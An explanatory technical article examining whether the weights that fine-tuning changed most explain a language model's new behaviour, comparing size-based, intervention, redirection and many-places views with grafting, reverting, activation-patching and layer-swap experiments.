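# Do the weights that training changed most explain what a language model learned?

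## What a weight difference is and what it means to explain a behavior

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. What it computes depends on its weights (also called parameters), the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text, which produces the base model. They then fine-tune it on something narrower, so that it answers questions, follows instructions or refuses certain requests. Fine-tuning normally changes only the values of the weights and not the architecture, so anyone who has both versions can subtract the old weights from the new ones. The result is called the weight difference, and it is the exact amount by which each weight changed.

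A weight difference has one entry per weight, so it is very long. The natural way to shorten it is to sort the entries by size and look at the largest, assuming that the largest changes are where the new behavior lies. Testing that assumption takes care, because "where the behavior lies" can mean several things.

### Inside a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) summarizes how they process a prompt. The model splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words). In each of several dozen layers, it computes an internal state, a long list of numbers, for every token position. It then produces its answer from the final layer's state at the last position.

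Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention part moves information between positions. It consists of heads that work in parallel, each with four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine which earlier positions the head takes information from, and the value and output matrices determine what information it takes. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the state by one or two matrices to get the activations of several thousand "neurons", and another matrix turns those activations back into a list of the original length.

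Neither part overwrites the state. Each computes something from it and adds the result, so that, leaving out a rescaling step, a layer turns the state $z$ into

$$z' = z + \text{Attn}(z), \qquad z'' = z' + \text{MLP}(z').$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel between layers. If training changes a weight in layer 3, the sum that reaches layers 4, 5 and 30 changes too, and those layers may then produce different outputs even if their own weights did not change. A large weight change can also add a signal that no later layer uses, which leaves the model's output unchanged.

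### Training after pretraining

Post-training is all training after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the model receives example dialogues, and each training step adjusts the weights to make the next token of the example more probable. The adjustment follows the gradient, which lists how fast a score rises as each weight increases. In reinforcement learning, the model generates several of its own answers to a prompt, a grader rates them, and training makes the better answers more probable and the worse ones less probable.

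Many models go through several such stages. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studies Tulu-3, whose developers took a base model from Meta and applied supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (training on pairs of a better and a worse answer), then reinforcement learning. "Base" can therefore mean the model before all of post-training or the model before a single stage, and the resulting weight differences may not look alike.

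LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper way to fine-tune. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze the original matrix $W$ and train two thin matrices whose product they add to it:

$$W + BA, \qquad B \text{ of size } d \times r, \quad A \text{ of size } r \times k.$$

The rank $r$ is small. In GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, a query matrix is 12,288 by 12,288 and has about 151 million weights, while a rank-4 LoRA adapter for that matrix has about 98,000. Since $B$ starts at zero, $BA$ is also zero before training, so its value after training is the weight difference and no subtraction is needed.

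### Measuring the difference

Write $\theta_{\text{base}}$ for all the weights of the base model, $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ for those of the fine-tuned model, and

$$\Delta = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{base}}.$$

A weight difference is also called a *task vector*. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) scales task vectors and adds them to a model or subtracts them from it.

For one weight, the size of the change is its absolute value. For a matrix, the usual measure is the Frobenius norm of the difference, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

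$$\|\Delta W\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (\Delta W_{ij})^2}$$

Because the norm squares each entry, a few large entries can dominate the total. A matrix with large weights may change more in absolute terms but less in proportion, so researchers often report the relative change, $\|\Delta W\|_F / \|W\|_F$. For one query matrix in the middle of GPT-3, Hu and colleagues give a norm of 61.95 for the original weights and 6.91 for a rank-4 adapter's change, a relative change of about 11 percent.

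A norm gives the size of a change and leaves out its direction. The singular value decomposition supplies that by splitting the difference into simple pieces:

$$\Delta W = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top.$$

Each piece responds to one direction in the matrix's input (the right singular vector $v_k$) and adds to one direction in its output (the left singular vector $u_k$), with a strength $\sigma_k$. The squares of the strengths add up to the squared Frobenius norm, and a LoRA adapter of rank 4 has at most four pieces. Hu and colleagues used this decomposition to compare an adapter's directions with the original matrix $W$. The part of $W$ along the adapter's four pairs of directions had a norm of 0.32, compared with 0.02 along random directions and 21.67 along the strongest directions of $W$ itself. The adapter had strengthened directions that were present but weak in $W$, by a factor of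 about 21. These numbers describe the geometry of the matrices, but like every quantity in this subsection, they are computed without any prompt or answer.

### Four questions in one

Suppose fine-tuning has taught a model to write in capital letters when the user asks for it. Let $s(\theta)$ be a behavior score, say the share of such requests that the model with weights $\theta$ fulfills, and let

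$$G = s(\theta_{\text{ft}}) - s(\theta_{\text{base}})$$

be the gap between the two models. "Where is the behavior?" then runs together four questions: which weights moved, which changes suffice for the behavior, which changes are necessary for it, and which weights carry out the computation, moved or not. To put any of them to a chosen set of weights, let $m$ be a mask, a list with a 1 for each weight in the set and a 0 for every other, and let $\odot$ stand for multiplication entry by entry.

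How much of the movement the set accounts for is a matter of arithmetic on the weights alone:

$$\text{moved}(m) = \frac{\|m \odot \Delta\|^2}{\|\Delta\|^2}.$$

To find out whether the changes suffice, one copies them into the base model and runs it. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, named this operation grafting, and they call picking out the most-moved weights a "naive attempt" at locating a skill. As a fraction of the gap, the effect of a graft is

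$$\text{graft}(m) = \frac{s(\theta_{\text{base}} + m \odot \Delta) - s(\theta_{\text{base}})}{G}.$$

Necessity calls for the opposite operation, reverting. One starts from the fine-tuned model, sets the chosen weights back to their base values, and sees how much of the behavior goes away:

$$\text{revert}(m) = \frac{s(\theta_{\text{ft}}) - s(\theta_{\text{ft}} - m \odot \Delta)}{G}.$$

*Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) does this with blocks of four layers at a time.

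Both fractions can fall below 0 or rise above 1, since a partial change may make the behavior weaker than in the base model or stronger than in the fine-tuned one. When the gap is small, dividing by it magnifies noise.

Grafting and reverting also overlap more than their names suggest. A base model with the changes in $m$ added is the very same model as a fine-tuned one with all the *other* changes removed, and so

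$$\text{graft}(m) = 1 - \text{revert}(1 - m).$$

A single hybrid therefore tests two different sets of changes, one for necessity and the other for sufficiency. *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (2026), a study of speech models, joins the first $n$ layers of the pretrained model to the remaining layers of the fine-tuned one, and also builds the reverse. The first hybrid tests whether the early changes are necessary and whether the late ones suffice. Testing whether the early changes suffice requires the reverse hybrid. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports swaps in both directions.

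The question about computation needs a different kind of test, because it concerns weights that may not have moved at all, and for those there is nothing to graft or revert. The standard tool is activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as overwriting some of a model's internal signals during a run with signals saved from another run. If $h_c$ is the signal that component $c$ (a head, a neuron, a layer) adds to the residual stream, and $h_c'$ is the replacement, then

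$$\text{patch}(c) = \frac{s(\theta_{\text{ft}}) - s(\theta_{\text{ft}};\; h_c \leftarrow h_c')}{G}.$$

The replacement can come from a different prompt or from the base model on the same prompt. In both cases, a component can get a high value on this measure even if its weights are identical to the base model's, because changes in earlier layers can alter its input.

Gupta and colleagues, for example, studied models that drop a correct multiple-choice answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. In three models, resetting the outputs of eight attention heads to what they were without the hint undid 69 to 92 percent of these switches, while resetting random sets of eight heads undid at most 8 percent. Those heads therefore take part in the computation, but when the researchers copied the base model's query and output weights into heads like these in the fine-tuned models, the rate of switching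 barely changed.

Terminology varies across this literature, which causes some confusion. *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (Abbes, Islah and colleagues, 2026) defines a layer's "Plasticity" as the Frobenius norm of its update and its "Necessity" as the rise in the pretrained model's loss when the layer is bypassed. Bypassing a layer removes everything it does, old and new, so Necessity belongs with the question about computation, even though it sounds like reverting, which undoes only the update.

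A weight change can also be necessary during training, a sense that none of the four formulas captures. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) studies a masked-word prediction model that benefited from a detour, a period of training on next-word prediction. Freezing layers 0 to 7 during the detour cut the model's test score from 61.6 to 59.3 percent, while freezing layers 8 to 14 left it at 61.2, so the changes in the low layers mattered during training. But copying the finished low layers into a model trained without the detour gave a worse result than either original model, because the layers above had adapted to different low layers. Grafting and reverting test the finished weights, so they may not show which changes mattered during training.

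### Estimating effects from gradients

Testing weights one at a time requires running the model on many prompts for each weight, or at least for each neuron. A gradient estimates the effects of all the weights at once, but it requires a score that varies smoothly, such as the probability of a particular answer, instead of a count of successes.

Start with a single weight $i$ and move it from its base value by $\Delta_i$. If $g_i = \partial s / \partial \theta_i$ is the gradient of the score at the base model, then for a small enough move the score changes by about $g_i \Delta_i$, just as the height gained on a slope is roughly its steepness times the distance. For a whole set of weights, the first-order Taylor expansion adds these products up:

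$$s(\theta_{\text{base}} + m \odot \Delta) - s(\theta_{\text{base}}) \approx \sum_i m_i\, \Delta_i\, g_i.$$

Dividing the sum by $G$ gives an estimate of $\text{graft}(m)$. This method is called first-order attribution. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to screen heads and neurons, then grafts the promising ones.

The formula shows at once why size can mislead. The effect of a change is a product, and the norm contains only one of the factors. Take a model with two weights:

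| | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
| Change $\Delta$ | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Share of the squared change | 99% | 1% |
| Gradient of the behavior score | 0.1 | 20 |
| Change × gradient | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Share of the estimated effect | 5% | 95% |

Weight A moved ten times as far as weight B and holds 99 percent of the squared change (0.0100 out of 0.0101). But weight B accounts for 95 percent of the effect (0.20 out of 0.21), because the score is two hundred times as sensitive to it. Copying only weight A's fine-tuned value into the original model would recover about 5 percent of the behavior. These numbers are made up to show that such a case is mathematically possible. Only experiments can show how often it happens in real fine-tuning.

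The sign of each weight's effect also matters. If the gradient for B had been −20, the change in B would have lowered the score by 0.20 while the change in A raised it by 0.01, for a total of −0.19. Adding the absolute values would still have given 0.21, as if both changes had pushed the score in the same direction.

The Taylor expansion drops all terms in which changes multiply each other, so the estimate works best when the fine-tuned model stays close to the base. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an upper bound on the error and keeps the model close by penalizing distance from the pretrained weights during training. Without such a penalty, the model isn't guaranteed to stay close. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested the approximation on CLIP, a family of models that match images with text.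 They added up the weight differences from eight image-classification tasks and applied a scaled sum to both the real network and its first-order approximation. In the smallest model, average accuracy rose from 48.4 to 71.4 percent in the real network but only to 57.1 percent in the approximation. Across three model sizes, the approximation achieved between 38 and 52 percent of the real network's gain.

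The gradient estimate does somewhat better at the easier task of ranking components. Sun and colleagues compared the estimates with exact grafts in Llama models, scoring each component by how far it restored an internal signal linked to instruction following. The two methods shared about two thirds of their top 20 heads. They agreed on 80 percent of the top 1,000 neurons in a 3-billion-parameter model, but only 49 percent in a 13-billion-parameter model. The exact test of the larger model's neurons took about twenty days of computing, while the estimate took 28 seconds. The gradient is therefore a sensible way to list candidates, but they still need to be tested with exact grafts.

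### Changes that act together

In the two-weight example the effects simply add up, so grafting a weight and reverting it give the same answer. Real networks are less obliging. Suppose that training has altered two attention heads, and that either one can pick up the request for capital letters without help from the other. Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 where the head has its fine-tuned weights and 0 where it has its base weights. The behavior score is then

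$$s = a + b - ab,$$

which is 1 if either change is present and 0 if neither is. Reverting the first head leaves the score at 1. So does reverting the second. A researcher who went through the model one head at a time would conclude that neither change was necessary, and reverting both would abolish the behavior completely.

In the opposite arrangement, one head finds the request and the other acts on what the first one found. Then $s = ab$, and neither change affects $s$ without the other.

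| Share of the gap | Either change is enough | Both changes are required |
|---|---|---|
| Graft one change | 100% | 0% |
| Revert one change | 0% | 100% |
| Revert both changes | 100% | 100% |
| First-order estimate for each change | 100% | 0% |

The first-order estimates add up to 200 percent of the gap in one case and to zero in the other. A common fix, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the base weights to the fine-tuned ones. Here it assigns 50 percent to each change in both cases, so the estimates add up to the full gap but no longer distinguish a redundant change from an indispensable one.

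Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point about internal signals, using OR gates and AND gates instead of the two formulas, and both patterns occur in trained models. Backup heads are an example of redundancy. They do little until a researcher disables the head that normally does the job, and in one measurement they compensated for about 70 percent of the loss. A test that Sun and colleagues ran on requests to answer in capital letters shows dependence. Disabling a few attention heads identified by activation patching sharply degraded performance, but restoring those heads alone in the base model recovered only a limited part of it.

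A complete account would have to test every combination of changes. With $n$ components there are $2^n$ hybrids, as Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka attribution*. Even if each layer counts as one component, a 32-layer model has more than four billion. They instead search for a good mask by gradient descent, and in one 8-billion-parameter model they removed a trained behavior by returning 1 percent of the weights to their base values. Such a search finds one set of changes that works, but other sets may work equally well where training has left redundant components.

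## Four views of where a trained behavior lies

Researchers disagree about what they can learn by subtracting a base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version, and four views recur in their papers. The size view is that the largest changes mark where the behavior lies. The intervention view is that researchers can locate the behavior only by altering the model and measuring the behavior again. The redirection view is that training mostly puts existing mechanisms to new use, so most of the explanation lies in weights that barely changed. The many-places view is that several parts of the model could produce the behavior equally well, and looking for a single location is a mistake. Few researchers argue for any of these views outright. More often, they assume one while studying something else.

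### Large changes mark the place

The case for the size view starts from how training works. In plain gradient descent, each step moves every weight against the gradient of the loss, the number that training tries to lower. If $g_i$ now stands for the gradient of the loss and $\eta$ for the learning rate, a small constant, then $\Delta_i = -\eta g_i$. To first order, the loss falls by

$$-\sum_i g_i \Delta_i = \eta \sum_i g_i^2 = \frac{1}{\eta} \sum_i \Delta_i^2.$$

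So in one small step, a weight's share of the squared change equals its share of the improvement. The earlier example, in which weight A moved ten times as far as weight B but mattered far less, could not come from one such step on the behavior score itself, because weight B had two hundred times the gradient of weight A and would have moved two hundred times as far.

Real fine-tuning takes many steps, usually with an optimizer that rescales the gradient. It also lowers the loss on all of the training text, and only part of that text may relate to the behavior in question. The equality therefore no longer holds exactly, and anyone who uses the weight difference to locate the behavior has to assume that the equality still holds closely enough.

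*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* makes that assumption explicit, stating that the intensity of the updates "reflects the adaptation effort allocated to each layer". It reports the largest changes in the top layers and concludes that new information overwrites old information there, although training only the middle layers gave the best results. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a transformer trained on orbital trajectories. Fine-tuning changed its early layers by less than 2 percent and its deep layers by more than 10 percent, and the paper infers that the optimizer "selectively targets" the deep layers and overwrites the model's knowledge of physics there.

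Other papers assume that the weights that changed most hold what the model learned. *SEFE* (2025) relies on this when it protects the positions where a LoRA update has its largest entries. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) uses the size of the changes to explain why fine-tuning improved a 4-bit version of a model less than the 16-bit version. A group of modules called shared experts accounted for 43 percent of the squared change in the 16-bit model but did not change in the 4-bit version. This explanation is a reasonable guess, and restoring the shared experts in the 16-bit model to their original weights would test it.

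The most detailed example comes from chess. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, an open 14-billion-weight model, to choose moves by "latent" reasoning. At four points before it answers, the model takes its final internal state as the next input instead of producing a word. Kshirsagar then applied 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded legal and strong moves. On 100 test positions, legal moves rose from 48 to 61 percent and false announcements of checkmate fell from 19 to none. In a later run on 1,000 positions, the trained model made legal moves 57 percent of the time and falsely announced checkmate five times. The model chose a chess engine's preferred move about one time in ten throughout, with no improvement from the reinforcement learning.

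Kshirsagar bases part of the case for where the gain comes from on interventions on the four latent states. Replacing the states with a fixed vector, or with random noise of the same norm, left the share of legal moves about the same, both before and after reinforcement learning. Removing the states lowered it slightly. Setting them to exact zeros left only 1 percent of moves legal before reinforcement learning and 9 percent after. The gain therefore doesn't depend on what the latent states contain, and Kshirsagar concludes that it lies in the weights. This is well supported for one training run of one model, but it is a modest conclusion, because any fine-tuned model differs from its starting point only in its weights.

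Kshirsagar's claim about which weights hold the mechanism rests only on the size of their changes, since all the interventions were on the latent states. Across the 280 matrices that the LoRA adapters cover, 86.2 percent of the squared change was in MLP matrices, and 56.5 percent was in a single type, the gate matrix, which helps set how active each neuron is. The change within each matrix was also concentrated in a few directions, equivalent on average to 2.5 singular-value components out of a possible 32. Kshirsagar takes these results to give the mechanism "a physical location".

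The 86.2 percent is also close to what an even spread of the change would have given, since MLP matrices hold about 81 percent of the weights in the matrices concerned, going by Qwen3-14B's dimensions. The gate matrices hold 27 percent of the weights but account for more than half of the squared change. All 40 layers contributed comparable amounts. The missing experiment, as Kshirsagar says, is to copy the dominant directions of change into the model from before reinforcement learning, or remove them from the model after it, and count the legal moves.

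### Only intervention can tell

People who hold the intervention view can accept the arithmetic of a single gradient step, but they object that the total change in a weight after training no longer shows how much that change helped. Panigrahi and colleagues rejected the set of weights that moved most because that set was neither a concise description of a skill nor closely tied to the task. They searched for a better set and recovered most of a fine-tuned model's accuracy from about 0.01 percent of its weights.

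The effect of a weight change is easiest to separate from its size when an experiment holds size roughly constant. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) does this with small subsets of a LoRA adapter's parameters, some chosen at random and others for their high scores on measures of importance. The effective weight change was similar, but the model's most likely next tokens stayed almost the same as the base model's with the random subsets and changed with the selected ones. Most of the selected parameters were in lower layers, but the predictions that the researchers read from each layer changed most in the later ones, so a change can appear far from the weights that caused it.

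Effects on internal signals are no more reliable as a guide. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, on sentiment classification, translation and question answering. They measured how far the attention patterns in each layer shifted. They also estimated which components the task depended on, using a gradient-based approximation of activation patching, and confirmed with actual patching that these components mattered more than random ones. The layers whose attention patterns shifted most were mostly not those with the most important components. This is evidence against a general rule that whatever changes most matters most. It is weaker evidence about weights, because both measurements concern signals, and because pretraining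 may be what made a component important for the task.

*Recurrent Knowledge Identification and Fusion for Language Model Continual Learning* (2025) reports a similar mismatch for weights. The updates were generally large, but only a subset of the parameters had high importance scores, mainly in the part of the model that processes the input. These scores are estimates, so under a strict version of the intervention view they must also be tested by experiment.

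Activation patching can single out a component whose weights never changed in training, so Sun and colleagues intervene on the weights themselves to find out what training stored in them.

### Training redirects what was already there

The superficial alignment hypothesis is the best-known statement of the redirection view. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* that models acquire their knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that later training teaches them which of the formats they already know they should use with users. If that is right, a few examples should be enough to teach this. The researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and answers, 750 from online forums and 250 that they wrote or selected by hand. Human judges rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43 percent of comparisons. They also tended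 to prefer it to a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

Scores on a preference test of this kind depend heavily on format and tone, which, under the hypothesis, a few examples should be enough to teach. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Raghavendra and colleagues that formatting and style stop improving after about 100 examples, while reasoning continues to improve with more data.

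By 2026 the hypothesis had become a claim about information. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task $T$, for someone who already has a model with weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program $P$ that uses the model and scores at least $\delta$:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}.$$

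The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or the weights of an adapter. The hypothesis is then that many hard tasks have short programs once a pretrained model is available. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised a 32-billion-parameter base model from under 30 percent to 72.2 percent on grade-school math problems. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4 percent, and much longer ones added little. These results are compatible with the finding about reasoning, since a higher target score may require more information.

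The smallest model they studied has 3 billion weights, and their largest fine-tuning dataset is 30 million bits, or a hundredth of a bit per weight. Fine-tuning on that dataset can change all 3 billion weights, but most of those changes cannot be separate pieces of what the model learned. But a short program does not necessarily mean a small or local weight change. Some of the shortest programs are prompts, which change no weights, and training on a small amount of data may still change every weight.

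For reinforcement learning, the same dispute is about whether training creates abilities or only makes rare successes common. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reviews both sides. Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained this way solve more problems on the first attempt, but their base models often catch up given enough attempts. In the same year, Yuan and colleagues taught a model individual functions while withholding their combinations, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to combine them.

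According to Qu, what reinforcement learning can do depends on the base model. If the model sometimes produces a complete solution, reinforcement learning can make that solution more frequent. If it has all the component skills but never combines them, there may be no complete solution to reward. In Qu's tests on three small models, some reliably carried out every component step but still failed to improve, because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest amount of supervised training on combinations of steps was enough for them to start improving.

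Two other papers from 2026 challenge a strong redirection view. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that a correct reward that gives feedback often enough can teach behaviors that the base model had almost no chance of producing. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites ProRL, a 2025 study that argues that prolonged reinforcement learning enables a model to solve some problems that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling.

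All of this concerns what a model can do. A base model's occasional success shows that the ability existed before fine-tuning, but the redirection view also requires that the weights that carry out the behavior in the fine-tuned model predate it, which that success does not show.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. They ran the base model Llama-3.1-8B on reasoning traces and extracted a direction from its internal states shortly before the backtracking began. Adding this direction to the states of a reasoning model fine-tuned from the same base made it backtrack more, but adding it to the base model's states did not make the base model backtrack. The direction was therefore already present in the base model, and fine-tuning changed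 its effect on behavior.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, built hybrids in which the base model generates the text. Wherever the base model and the reasoning model would choose different next tokens, the reasoning model's internal state selects one of 5 to 15 vectors to add to the base model's state. In four pairs where the reasoning model was trained with reinforcement learning, the hybrids closed about 76 percent of the gap between the two models on math tests, compared with about 11 percent in four pairs where it had learned by imitating another model's reasoning. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while imitation adds new ones, though they allow that better vectors might have closed more of the gap.

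This strongly supports redirection for reinforcement learning, because the hybrid leaves every base weight unchanged. But the reasoning model must still run alongside the base model to determine when to intervene and with which vector. The "when", which training is supposed to have added, therefore still comes from the fine-tuned weights, and the experiment does not show which ones. On one of the imitation pairs, the same pair that Ward and colleagues studied, the hybrid recovered essentially nothing. The two results are compatible if the base model has a signal for backtracking but lacks the mechanism that acts on it.

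### Many places would do

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, apply a stricter standard to any claim about where a behavior lies. If altering one part of a model produces the behavior, that part is special only if altering other parts does not work as well. When they tested this on truthfulness, optimized edits at random attention heads were often as effective as edits at the heads that a standard method had selected. The architecture makes this result less surprising, because every head and MLP adds to the same residual stream, so many components can push the sum in a useful direction.

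If changes in many different places could produce the same behavior, separate training runs might settle on different ones. Kshirsagar's chess experiments provide weak evidence of this. A second model, trained with the same reward but reasoning in words, also stopped announcing false checkmates on the test positions. Yet the cosine similarity between the two models' weight changes was only 0.034, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation. Kshirsagar stresses that the overlap, though small, was positive in most matrices. For the many-places view, it matters more that both models made the same improvement with so little overlap. The two runs also differed in starting point and reasoning format, so runs that differ only in their random seed would be a better test.

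Even if a behavior can be edited in many places, it can't be edited everywhere. In *Not How Many, But Which*, random subsets of parameters had almost no effect on the model's predictions, even though they included trained ones. Whole attention heads may offer enough room for an effective edit when scattered parameters do not.

Someone who holds one of the other views could reply that a behavior that could have ended up in many places may still have ended up in one. Wang and Veitch searched for new edits, whereas a weight difference records the changes that one training run made. To rule out a single location in that run, a researcher would have to find separate sets of the run's own changes that each produce the behavior.

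### Where the views conflict

Separating the four questions from the previous section removes some of the disagreement. Suppose that fine-tuning makes one large change in an early layer, which activates existing mechanisms in later layers. The size view is then right about which change is enough to produce the behavior, and the redirection view is right about which weights do most of the computing. If changing any of several early components could have activated the same mechanisms, the many-places view is right too.

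The intervention view is a rule about evidence and doesn't predict where a behavior lies, so an experiment that follows it could show that the size view is right. Panigrahi and colleagues combined the two views by starting their search from the weights that moved most. The set they ended up with contained many of the same weights, partly because they had designed the search to stay close to its starting set.

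Experiments can settle the remaining conflicts, which are whether the size of a weight change predicts its effect, whether newly changed or older weights carry out the behavior, and whether one set of changes has a special role.

| View | Counts for it | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Grafting the most-changed weights recovers much more of the behavior than grafting equally many others | Changes with a small share of the squared total recover most of the behavior |
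| Intervention | Rankings by size and by measured effect often disagree | The two rankings agree so regularly that size alone would do |
| Redirection | Components with nearly unchanged weights carry out the behavior | The behavior depends on components with a new function, which they lose when their own weights go back to base values |
| Many places | Separate sets of changes each suffice, or repeated training runs use different ones | Only one small set works, and independent runs arrive at it again |

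The top row compares the most-changed weights with equally many random weights. The most-changed 1 percent contains more total change than a random 1 percent, so it has an advantage even if large changes are no more useful for their size than small ones. The two sets could instead be matched on squared change, which would require more weights in the random set. These comparisons answer different questions, so a result on one does not settle the other. Matching the number of weights tests whether sorting by size is a good way to find a small set that works, while matching squared change tests whether large changes have more effect than expected from their size.

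## Do the layers that changed most carry the behavior?

Layers are a convenient unit for testing whether the largest weight changes explain what a model learned. A model has only a few dozen layers, so researchers can add up the squared change in each one, then test the effect of that change by moving whole layers between two versions of the model. A fair test measures both the size and the effect of the same weight difference. Many layer-level studies measure only one, or measure the two on different pairs of models.

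### Swapping layers between two reinforcement learning runs

Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, measured both in a 64-layer, 32-billion-parameter model that writes programs for coding contests. A contest program must give correct answers within limits on time and memory, so a program that tries every possibility may pass the tests with small inputs but time out on large ones. They ran reinforcement learning several times from the same supervised fine-tuned model, varying only how strict the reward was. The loosest reward required a program to pass only the tests with inputs shorter than 100 characters, while the strictest required it to pass every test.

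The resulting models solved about the same share of hard problems but failed in different ways. Those trained with a loose reward wrote more programs that exceeded the limits, while those trained with a strict reward wrote more programs that crashed or gave wrong answers. The behavior to locate is therefore the tendency to write slow programs.

Zheng and colleagues subtracted the weights of a loosely rewarded model from those of a strictly rewarded one. The squared difference was spread almost evenly across the 64 layers. Layers 2 to 63, counting from 0, each held close to the 1.56 percent that an even spread would give, with layers 24 to 36 slightly above it. Only layers 0 and 1 were well below. Each layer's difference was also spread over many directions, with the ten strongest singular-value components accounting for only 10 to 19 percent of its variance.

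The researchers then built hybrids that took the first $k$ layers from one model and the rest from the other, in both directions. They also exchanged blocks of middle layers. Hybrids that switched models at layer 16 or layer 48 had timeout counts within six of one of the original models. Exchanging layers 16 to 47 reproduced the whole shift in behavior or slightly more, and exchanging only layers 24 to 31 reproduced about half of it.

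| Layers | Approximate share of the squared change | Share of the shift in behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | just under 25% | almost none |
| 16–47 | just over 50% | all |
| 24–31 (part of the row above) | just over 12.5% | about half |
| 48–63 | about 25% | almost none |

The change was spread nearly evenly across the layers, which explains the middle column. Layers 24 to 31 had about four times the effect expected from their share of the change. The outer 32 layers held almost half of the change but had hardly any effect.

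Hybrids can fail because layers from different models may not work together, but all of these hybrids solved between 32.8 and 37.4 percent of the hard problems. The swaps therefore changed how the model failed without damaging its ability to solve problems. Putting the strict model's middle layers into the loose model produced the strict model's behavior, and the reverse swap removed it, so those layers were both sufficient and necessary for the behavior.

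Zheng and colleagues describe the result as a dissociation between the size of the changes and their effect. The experiment shows that a layer's share of the change is not a reliable measure of its share of the behavior, but it is weaker evidence against using size to decide where to look first. Someone who ranked the layers by size of change would have started with layers 24 to 36, which include the entire block responsible for half of the shift. This overlap could be a coincidence, because the peak in size is slight and comes from one pair of models.

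The comparison is also between two trained endpoints, and not between a base model and its fine-tuned version. If $\Delta_{\text{strict}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{loose}}$ are the changes that each run made to their common starting point, then

$$\theta_{\text{strict}} - \theta_{\text{loose}} = \Delta_{\text{strict}} - \Delta_{\text{loose}}.$$

Whatever both runs learned in the same way cancels out, so the result shows only which layers make one model's programs faster than the other's. What reinforcement learning taught both models about programming may lie in other layers.

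Differences that arose by chance do not cancel. The two runs trained on different samples of the model's own programs, so they would probably have drifted apart even with identical rewards. Suppose the difference in layer $\ell$ is the sum of a part $b_\ell$ that affects the behavior and a part $n_\ell$ that is random drift. If the two point in unrelated directions, their squared norms roughly add up:

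$$\|\delta_\ell\|^2 \approx \|b_\ell\|^2 + \|n_\ell\|^2.$$

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that drift contributes 1 unit of squared change in every layer and the behavior adds 0.1 units in the middle layers only. The middle layers then hold 1.1 units and the others 1, so the profile is almost flat even though all the change that produces the behavior is in the middle layers. The pattern in the real model resembles this one. Subtracting the weights of two models trained with the same reward but different random seeds would test this explanation directly. If that difference were just as large and flat, then most of the squared change would have nothing to do with how fast the programs run. The researchers repeated their training with different seeds, so suitable pairs of models may already exist.

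### Supervised fine-tuning and the middle layers

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* measured how much each layer changed in OLMo 2 13B, an open 13-billion-parameter model. The change was about 0.05 in the early layers, rose steadily after the midpoint and exceeded 0.10 in the last layer. The paper attributes this to a training signal that is strongest near the output. The measurement covers only the attention matrices and leaves out the MLPs, which hold most of a layer's weights.

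To find out which layers matter, the researchers replaced blocks of the base model with the corresponding blocks of the fine-tuned one. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and university subjects, replacing the first fifth of the layers lowered the score by 0.001, replacing the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. Taken at face value, this counts against the size view, because replacing the layers that typically change most made the model slightly worse, while replacing layers that change less made it slightly better.

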